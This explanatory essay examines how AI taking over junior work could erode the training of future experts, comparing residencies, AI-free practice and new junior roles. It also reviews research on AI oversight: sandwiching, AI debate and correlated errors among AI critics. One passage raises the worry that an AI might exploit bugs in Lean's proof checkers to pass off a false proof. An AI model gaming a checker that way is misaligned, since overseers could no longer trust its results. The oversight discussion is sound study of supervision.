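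In this model, people can borrow freely and the job market works perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on poaching or on wages hitting zero. Long-run output falls if automation saves only a little money and rises if it saves a lot. People who are already senior when AI arrives would lose from a policy that prevented the fall, because they get the higher pay without ever having had the lower pay.

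Asriyan and colleagues also tested their predictions against data from American industries that adopted robots. Where robots took over mainly junior tasks, employment fell further, the workforce got older and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened. In their model, fitted to the American economy, the savings from robots would have raised total output, but so many people left the labor force that GDP hardly grew. Robots are different from AI that drafts contracts, however, and other changes in those industries could explain part of the pattern.

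In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, expensive workers give firms more reason to automate, which suggests another problem with the objection. A firm short of mid-level associates might buy better software instead of training more people. Partners' pay also may not rise much until many of today's partners have retired, and associates hired then would need years to replace them.

Still, higher pay for experts can help sustain training. In Garicano and Rayo's model, an associate will do more low-paid work for a partner if a trained lawyer's skills are worth more. The objection is therefore strongest where AI makes experts much more valuable and beginners can still do some work that AI can't.

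### Evidence for the assumptions

Garicano and Rayo's threshold is a mathematical result, so a firm must estimate its own ratio to use it. Kellogg Insight says the firm would have to track how much value a highly trained person produces with AI and how much AI produces alone. That is hard in law, where a partner's main contribution may be preventing a dispute. The estimate could also change with every new AI model.

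Ide cites some direct evidence for the assumption about mentors. Emanuel and colleagues studied a large company that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers also became more likely to hire them away, as one would expect from Becker's problem. In another study Ide cites, Oyer found that economists who graduated into a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research years later. These studies suggest that early placements have lasting effects, but they don't show that AI moves juniors away from the best mentors.

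Afrouzi and colleagues cite Shen and Tamkin's programming trial as preliminary evidence that AI use reduces learning. But the trial was too short to show that skill grows in proportion to the range of tasks people do. The research on doctors' training hours doesn't test this either, because it concerns shorter hours rather than a narrower range of tasks.

Beane's research on robotic surgery offers better support for the idea behind the training bargain, that seniors teach less when they need juniors less. But protecting patients gave those surgeons another reason to keep the controls.

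Employers generally don't say they plan to stop hiring juniors. In a March 2026 survey of about 1,500 executives and senior talent leaders, reported by McKinsey Quarterly, nearly three times as many expected AI to increase entry-level hiring that year as expected a decrease. Plans can change, and these answers don't fit well with the payroll data. A third of employers in the same survey also said AI had already reduced the basic tasks juniors learn from. If both answers are accurate, some firms will hire more juniors but give each of them fewer of these tasks.

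## What could replace the training that junior work provided?

Most of the cost of teaching an associate is the partner's time. Suppose a partner who bills $1,000 an hour spends five hours a week, 48 weeks a year, teaching an associate. The firm gives up $240,000 in fees and also pays the associate's salary. The associate's billable drafting used to cover much of this. If an AI does the drafting, someone else has to pay, and the main proposals differ on who.

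| Proposal | Who pays | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Residency programs | Employers, through a levy | In medicine, where American taxpayers pay much of the cost |
| Low-paid service after training | The trainee, later | In military medicine |
| Public subsidy | Taxpayers | Apprenticeships in many countries |
| Degrees that bring graduates above AI's level | Students or taxpayers | Only an idea so far |
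| Periods of work without AI | The employer, through slower work | A few American law firms |
| Reviewing AI output with a senior | The employer, through seniors' time | Several large employers have announced versions |

### Residencies outside medicine

The Brookings op-ed *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* proposes that other professions train junior workers the way hospitals train new doctors. Junior lawyers would shadow negotiations, practice courtroom arguments, gradually lead cases, and review their decisions with a mentor. Junior consultants would join client presentations from the first day. Employers that automate entry-level jobs would pay into a fund to support these programs.

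This plan leaves out the document review and contract drafting that AI can do. That might suit a future trial lawyer, but a partner who approves AI-drafted contracts needs to know contracts, and sitting in on negotiations may not teach enough about them.

American hospitals can afford residencies partly because the federal government helps pay for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* (2025) puts federal support at about $29 billion a year, most of it from Medicare. According to the same agency's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025*, Medicare paid $6.1 billion in fiscal 2023 toward direct costs such as residents' salaries and supervisors' time. It paid another $15.0 billion because patients cost more to treat in teaching hospitals, where residents may order extra tests. Together, these payments came to about $170,000 a year per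 resident. If 30,000 new lawyers a year each did a three-year residency, the same support per resident would cost about $15 billion a year.

A fund would also have to decide what training is worth, which has been difficult for Medicare. Its payments toward a resident's direct costs range from $14,000 to $307,000 a year, because the formula starts from what each hospital spent in a base year, usually in the mid-1980s. Advisers to Congress found that the payments for indirect costs may be up to twice what the evidence justifies. Medicare also doesn't subtract the money that residents' work brings in. It generally pays for no more residents at each hospital than the hospital trained in 1996, although Congress has added some positions. GAO, the congressional watchdog, expects the added positions to cost about $1.8 billion over their first nine years.

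Medical residency shows that a profession can keep hands-on junior work going when trainees don't fully pay for themselves, if someone makes up the difference. Because residency is itself junior work, its success isn't evidence that people can learn without such work. Licensing also helps sustain residency, since most states won't license a doctor who hasn't completed one. Consultants need no license, so a consulting firm could avoid running its own residency and hire people other firms had trained.

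Even with this funding, surgeons who used robots often gave residents little time at the controls. A fund that pays for each trainee's place would have the same weakness unless it also checked what trainees did.

It would also be hard to identify the employers that should pay, because most of the decline in American junior employment came from firms hiring fewer people, which is harder to detect than dismissals. Britain's apprenticeship levy avoids this problem by charging larger employers whether or not they automate, and they can recover the money only by spending it on approved training. But governments can also withdraw public funding for training. Solicitor News reports that since January 2026, government funding for solicitor apprenticeships in England has been limited to people who start between 16 and 21, with a few exceptions up to 24, which excludes many law graduates.

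Some countries already require aspiring lawyers to complete a kind of residency, like the one doctors do. Canadian Lawyer's *AI risks hollowing out the law firm apprenticeship model* lists articling in Canada, the Referendariat in Germany and two years of qualifying work in England. The English version guarantees time in a job more than any particular kind of practice. *Qualifying work experience*, from the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales, says trainees need exposure to at least two of the competences a solicitor must have. The solicitor who signs off on the two years doesn't have to confirm that the trainee is competent, since separate exams test that.

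The SRA's *Employers and qualifying work experience* also says that simulated legal services don't count toward qualifying as a solicitor. An English firm could replace lost drafting with well-designed exercises, but its trainees couldn't count those hours.

### Who else could pay?

An associate who can't pay for training now could agree to work for less later. If training costs $300,000 and the associate then accepts $40,000 a year below the market rate, the firm recovers its money in seven and a half years, ignoring interest. But a rival firm can offer the full market salary as soon as training ends.

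The US armed forces avoid this problem by paying for medical students' degrees in return for years of service, which officers can't quit for a better offer. A law firm could instead make departing associates repay the training costs they haven't yet worked off. A rival hiring an associate could pay that balance, so the firm that did the training would lose nothing. But an associate whom no rival wanted would have to either stay on the low salary or leave with the debt, and the firm could overstate what its training was worth.

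Public subsidies can fund training without putting trainees in debt. The Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock* credits subsidies with helping to raise the number of registered apprenticeships in the United States by 75% in ten years. In countries where apprenticeships are common, it says, governments contribute but employers pay most of the cost. Employers there worry less about poaching because their competitors are training people too. A temporary subsidy might therefore be enough to establish a system that employers then largely pay for. However, the 75% increase doesn't show how much the apprentices learned or whether subsidized apprenticeships would work in law or software.

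Rayo would prefer that universities bring students above AI's level, which would shift the cost of training from firms to students or taxpayers. But someone who begins a three-year degree in 2026 has to prepare for whatever AI can do in 2029. More lectures and textbooks would also mostly add codified knowledge, which AI already handles well.

Degrees could teach more judgment if students worked with real clients or studied old cases. The SRA already counts work in student law clinics toward the two years of work experience that solicitors need to qualify. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI changes the value of experience, suggests learning from historians, who study decisions made before they were born by reconstructing what people knew at the time. Law students could do the same with a contract that ended up in court, deciding what they would have changed in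 it and only then reading the judgment.

### Doing the work before using AI

Some law firms make new associates practice without AI. In 2026, the New York firm Barclay Damon began requiring associates in their first three years to hand in their own draft or outline before they use AI on it. Its managing partner, Connie Cahill, described the rule at a bar association event (Alexander, 2026, *Managing Partners Underscore That Training and Oversight Are Critical*). Bond, Schoeneck & King bars new lawyers from using AI tools at all. Tully Rinckey asks job applicants to analyze a realistic case without AI, and a senior lawyer then goes over new hires' work with them every day for six to 12 months.

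These rules preserve hands-on junior work even where a machine could do it more cheaply. An associate who drafts 80 contracts a year by hand, at six hours each, would spend 480 hours on them, about a quarter of a 2,000-hour year. Clients may refuse to pay for those hours, leaving the firm to bear the cost. Barclay Damon's version probably teaches more than a complete ban, because associates can compare their own drafts with the AI's suggestions. However, the partners described policies and gave no evidence that their associates had become better lawyers.

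The rules are also hard to enforce. Tully Rinckey's applicants have 24 hours to answer and must certify that they didn't use AI, so the firm has to trust them. Its managing partner, Allen Shoikhetbrod, expects it will be hard to take AI away from people who already rely on it.

A supervised test would be more reliable. Yao recommends such checkpoints for elite programmers, but has evidence only that they filter people, not that they change how people practice. A law firm that tested associates before promotion could avoid promoting unqualified ones, but it would still be short of partners if too few passed.

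Practice without AI also needs feedback, which the Polish doctors may have lacked on their AI-free days. So Tully Rinckey's daily meetings may matter more than the test it gives applicants.

*The Capability Transfer* proposes a different kind of unaided practice, "frontier apprenticeship", in which firms give juniors some of the work that AI can't yet do, accepting lower quality now in order to have experts later. Unlike drafting a routine contract by hand, this gives juniors practice at tasks the firm still needs people for. It also exposes clients to more mistakes, since no AI can do the task instead. According to the paper, its model may overstate the drop in quality because it can't represent an AI that helps with a task but leaves the solving to the learner, as the hint-giving version of GPT-4 did for the Turkish pupils.

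A second essay from Brookings argues for carefully sequencing AI use rather than prohibiting it, with a higher bar for unrestricted use than schools set for calculators. Barclay Damon's rule sequences AI use in this way, both within each task and over an associate's first three years.

### New kinds of junior jobs

IBM has made the best-known promise to keep hiring beginners. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the company would triple its entry-level hiring, including for software developers. The plan covers US hiring in 2026. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, gave the supply of future experts as a reason. Without new juniors, LaMoreaux said in IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, "There's no pipeline; the well simply dries up." PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles* notes that IBM declined to give hiring figures,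 so the number of new jobs is unknown. IBM also sells AI products, so it benefits from the message that AI creates jobs for beginners.

LaMoreaux said AI can now do most of what entry-level jobs involved two or three years ago. IBM's junior developers therefore write less routine code, check AI output for quality and bias, and work with clients much earlier. *9 in 10 HR leaders believe AI will create new entry-level roles* (Hale, 2026) reports that 94% of human resources leaders expect new entry-level jobs, mostly in managing and supervising AI, but this is a forecast, and these leaders may not control the hiring budget.

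Law firms have mostly announced training programs. Kennedys told the Law Gazette in November 2025 that AI could leave juniors without the practical exposure they need, and it is developing a program for them with Spellbrook, an AI company. Legal Cheek's *Ropes & Gray encourages junior lawyers to spend 20% of billable time* describes a pilot in which the firm's first-year associates can spend about 400 of their 1,900 billable hours learning to use AI. At the $400 to $600 an hour that Garicano gives for first-year associates, the firm could lose $160,000 to $240,000 in fees per associate if clients would otherwise have paid for those hours.

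That is a serious commitment, but the time is spent learning AI tools. In *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that people can learn to use AI well in weeks or months, while legal judgment takes years of drafting, negotiating and getting criticism from a senior partner. If they are right, the pilot covers the part of the training that was easiest to replace.

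### Harder work and more feedback

Redesigned junior jobs could be better than the old ones. Julian Taylor, senior partner of the law firm Simmons & Simmons, told the Solicitors Journal that firms have often protected juniors too much and given them too little contact with clients, whereas junior doctors make life-and-death decisions early on. Taylor hopes AI will free juniors for more demanding work. He also warned that drastically cutting the number of juniors would be dangerous, because firms would have nowhere to find their next partners.

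AI could also give associates feedback that partners don't have time to give. A partner might mark up one draft a week, but an AI can comment on every draft within minutes and explain the same point five times. AI advice helped trainees learn to read lung scans, for example. But an AI's comments on a contract may contain the same mistakes as its drafts, so someone still has to correct the associate where the AI can't.

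Matt Beane, who studied the surgical residents, now runs a company called SkillBench that tries to build such jobs. IBM's article describes a training exercise, lasting a few days, in which a senior engineer gives a small group of beginners a goal far beyond normal junior work, such as building a system that can serve a million users at once. The beginners use AI to try different approaches, and have to explain their choices and assumptions when the senior engineer questions them.

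Beane also scores each of a company's tasks by how much AI speeds it up and how much people learn from it. The company can then automate the tasks people learn little from and protect the ones they learn a lot from. This resembles the ACGME's proposal to stop hospitals from routinely relying on residents for chores. Scoring tasks this way is a sensible way to choose what juniors should keep doing, if the scores are accurate. But Beane has a company to promote, and the article gives no results for either method.

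There is little sign so far that employers in general are giving juniors harder work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift in job advertisements, though their data end in early 2025, before most of these announcements.

### Can beginners start by checking AI?

In a job built around reviewing AI output, novices start with the task that experts seem to do best. In the mammogram study, checking by inexperienced radiologists made the results worse. Roberts and Wilkins argue similarly that in law, people without expertise in the subject can't evaluate the AI's output.

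This is a good reason not to rely on a beginner's review, but beginners might still learn by reviewing. Gymnastics judges, for example, learn to score moves they can't perform. However, training with AI didn't make the lung scan trainees any better at catching the AI's errors, so beginners probably need someone who can tell them which errors they missed.

An associate and a partner could each review the same AI-drafted contract without seeing the other's comments. Suppose the partner finds five problems, and the associate finds two of them and objects to one clause that is fine. They then discuss the three missed problems and the false alarm. The associate gets clear feedback within a day, but the partner still has to do a full review, so the exercise saves the firm nothing until the associate can be trusted with some contracts.

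Real drafts may also contain too few errors to learn from. If one draft in 20 has a serious mistake and an associate reviews five a week, they will see about one serious mistake a month. The firm could plant errors in old contracts to give the associate more practice and to measure whether they are improving.

Beginners can do some checks. An associate can look up whether a case cited by the AI exists and supports the point, even if they would never notice that an important clause was missing. In October 2026, the SRA proposed that solicitors be required to check AI output against primary sources in legal research. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) reports that the proposal also adds a section on supervision, including oversight of technology. Solicitors would still need to be able to draft documents from start to finish, making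 "appropriate use" of technology. The proposals are still under consultation, but because the qualifying exams test these competences, the final wording could affect whether future solicitors have to show that they can draft without AI.

A firm could start associates on such checks, have them draft some contracts themselves, and let them review whole AI drafts once they could find most of the planted errors. This would take a lot of partners' time. Simmons & Simmons' *Legal talent 2.0* (2026) suggests treating some training as an investment, like research and development, because client work may no longer provide all of it. That would give the training its own budget, but a rival could still hire the associate after the firm had paid for the training.

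## Could other AI systems or automatic checks stand in for expert supervisors?

An associate who joins a law firm in 2026 may become a partner around 2036. AI models improve within months, so by then they may make few errors, or other software may catch the errors before the partner does. The first premise, that AI makes errors that people have to catch, would then be false, and the firm would have paid for skills it doesn't need.

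Recent events in mathematics make this argument hard to dismiss. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff report in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) that an AI model settled a famous question of Paul Erdős's about distances between points in May, and that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September. In the blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), a mathematician who had been translating a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form reports that an Anthropic model finished the job first.

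A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had publicly guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026).

If Tao can be wrong by 24 years, nobody should be confident about what AI won't be able to do by 2036. But mathematics probably suits AI unusually well, because software can check whether a proof is right. AI's progress in law or medicine will depend partly on whether similar software can check a contract or a diagnosis.

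### Checking a proof nobody has understood

Some work is easy to check even for people who could never do it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take months of computing, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying them.

Mathematicians can now check proofs in a similar way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer usually does it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks them.

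On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts check carefully.) The certification rested on four findings:

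1. Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checking programs that different people had written.

Only the first finding required knowledge of number theory. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the other checks using Claude Code, and his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. DeepTech notes that people had not yet understood the argument. For this task, software did the line-by-line checking that an expert would once have done.

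### What people still have to judge

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone has to check that the statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly.

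That slip is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. Accidentally making a statement too easy is worse, because an AI might then prove it and appear to have solved the real problem. The Riemann hypothesis was safe from this because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof, and experts had vetted it.

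Other statements are much harder to vet. Stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of what Mathlib already contains. An AI company has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the key definitions carefully.

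People also have to compare the code with the claims made for it. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

The checking programs need experts too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Breitner therefore wrote a checker that has been proved never to accept a false proof, and the community used it to check the Riemann proof.

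Formal checking greatly reduces how many experts a field needs to check its work, though it hasn't made them unnecessary. Once a few people have vetted a definition or a checking program, everyone can use it for millions of proofs. A law firm can't reuse a partner's judgment this way, since each client's situation is different.

### Correct answers without mathematicians

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao (2026) posted. They accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding. They point out that mathematicians often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. They write that in many fields, years of training have taught people to ask new questions as well as produce answers.

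Their argument would hold even if software did all the checking perfectly, because the people who write and vet definitions would still have to learn mathematics somehow. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He notes that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb, and that a community can work out together what an AI's proof means. But the members of that community would still need to know enough mathematics to do so.

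Such a community may be hard to keep. Brandenberger and two colleagues at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, and 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The researchers call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through email lists and word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer, and people who say they may leave don't always do so. But the survey may also understate current concern, because almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released 722 papers, and it closed before the Riemann proof.

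One respondent wrote their first paper because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. AI could now do them easily, but the work taught the respondent a lot and led to years of mentoring. Such calculations train a mathematician much as first contracts train a law associate. The respondent wants professors to keep giving students these projects even when ChatGPT could do them.

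### Can non-experts supervise with AI's help?

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have tested whether AI can help non-experts judge it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual design, called sandwiching. A non-expert who can't do the task supervises a more capable AI, using the help the researchers want to test. Experts who took no part in the process then judge the result. If the help works, the non-expert should do about as well as an expert supervisor would.

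An early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022) looked promising, because people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found that people who talked to the chatbot at length did worse on factual questions. Their explanation is that participants may have succeeded mostly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the chatbot's when they didn't. That requires no skill at catching errors, and it helps less as AI comes to know more than people do.

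Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning a chatbot. But the chatbot's first answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting them all.

In the second, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to look up, so they did no better than if they had accepted its answers without checking. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. These models are old, but the result should still concern a firm that hopes to have someone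 without legal training check its contracts.

Another proposal, from Irving and colleagues (2018), is to have two AIs argue opposite sides while a person decides who is right. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might recognize it once an opponent points it out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people in five experiments. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

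Debate between AIs raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing from only one AI, which might be arguing for either side, didn't help. By design, about half the judges began with a true belief about the topic and half with a false one. Debate seems to have corrected some misconceptions, but the judges were still only modestly more accurate than chance. Groups whose votes were weighted did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

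Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. With no false belief planted, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising for human supervisors but a doubtful basis for fully automatic ones. Still, both AI judges were far more accurate than the people before and after the debate, so a company that cared only about accuracy on questions like these would choose an AI judge.

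### AI critics and shared mistakes

AI can also supervise by writing criticism. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that weren't there, but less often when they worked with a person.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 60.0% of the criticisms by a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 to be correct, worthwhile and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people averaged almost nine, so the AI may have scored higher partly because it left out weaker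 points. Even so, about a quarter of the problems the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had mentioned.

If a firm replaced its partner with several AI reviewers, the benefit of each extra reviewer would depend on whether it caught errors the others missed. Suppose an AI's contracts contain 100 serious errors and one reviewer catches 80. A second reviewer that also catches 80% of errors, and whose misses are unrelated to the first's, would catch about 16 of the remaining 20, leaving four. If it misses the same errors as the first, all 20 remain.

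Current AI reviewers seem to be somewhere in between. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people. The AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't share, including a poor grasp of subfield-specific methods. Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Claude planted errors in code and other material, which Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 then reviewed. Their combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, though the automatic system that counted the matches may have missed some.

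Adding a person doesn't automatically fix this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and the human raters right on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect method of choosing between their answers could have beaten the AI alone by at most 8.9 percentage points, and simply combining the two gained 0.4. Real experts might have done better, but only if they knew things the AI didn't.

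The way AI help is presented also affects how much people trust it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that fact-checkers relied too much on an AI that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only the search results and evidence. A partner might likewise do better with an AI that shows the relevant law than with one that says a clause is safe.

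### Work without a formal standard

A programmer could have proved mathematically that the script for converting phone numbers never loses one. But someone would have had to think to ask for that proof, and the engineer in the example never suspected a problem. Of the five functions of supervision described earlier, automatic checks are best at detecting errors, but someone still has to specify what counts as an error.

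Contracts are even harder to check automatically. Software can confirm that every defined term has a definition or that the dates agree, but "protects the client" has no formal definition. Whether a contract does so depends on what the client wants, what a court would decide and what the other side will accept. An AI can judge these things, but then the firm is trusting the AI's judgment rather than a proof.

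Someone also has to answer for the result. Much of *When Does a Second Model Help?* was drafted and revised with Claude, but its author takes full responsibility for all of it. A client who loses money over a bad clause will similarly expect the firm to answer for it, whatever software checked the contract.

Some laws also require a competent person. Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires organizations using "high-risk" AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and scoring people's credit, but not ordinary contract drafting at a law firm. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed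 postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't specify how overseers should become competent, so it doesn't require hands-on junior work. An employer could comply by training people on simulators or old cases, if that made them competent, but not by replacing the overseer with a second AI, however accurate it is.

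### The cost of being wrong

Nobody knows whether AI will still need expert supervisors in 2036, so a profession has to weigh the risk of training people it won't need against the risk of a shortage. Suppose training 1,000 associates costs $300,000 each, or $300 million in total. The profession will have wasted that money if AI turns out not to need them. If AI does need them and nobody has trained them, the shortage could last the ten years it takes to train more. If that shortage would cost clients $5 billion, the training is worth paying for as long as the chance of needing these people is above 6%.

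The $5 billion is invented, and a real estimate would be little better than a guess. But one of the two mistakes is also easier to correct. A profession can stop training people in any year, once the evidence is good enough, but restarting takes much longer, especially if the people who could teach have retired.

A profession could also train fewer people. If AI does most of the checking, 200 new experts might be enough to handle the hardest cases and teach a larger group if necessary. This would work best in fields like mathematics, where one person's careful check can serve everybody. It would work badly where every case needs its own review, as with contracts, unless AI review becomes good enough that law firm partners need to read only a few of them.

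The associates would bear some of the risk. Someone who spends ten years learning to judge contracts and then finds that nobody needs the skill has lost more than the cost of the training. The young mathematicians who are thinking of leaving seem to have noticed this. A profession that wants to keep some experts in reserve may have to pay them more than the old training arrangement did, or promise them a job even if AI no longer needs checking.
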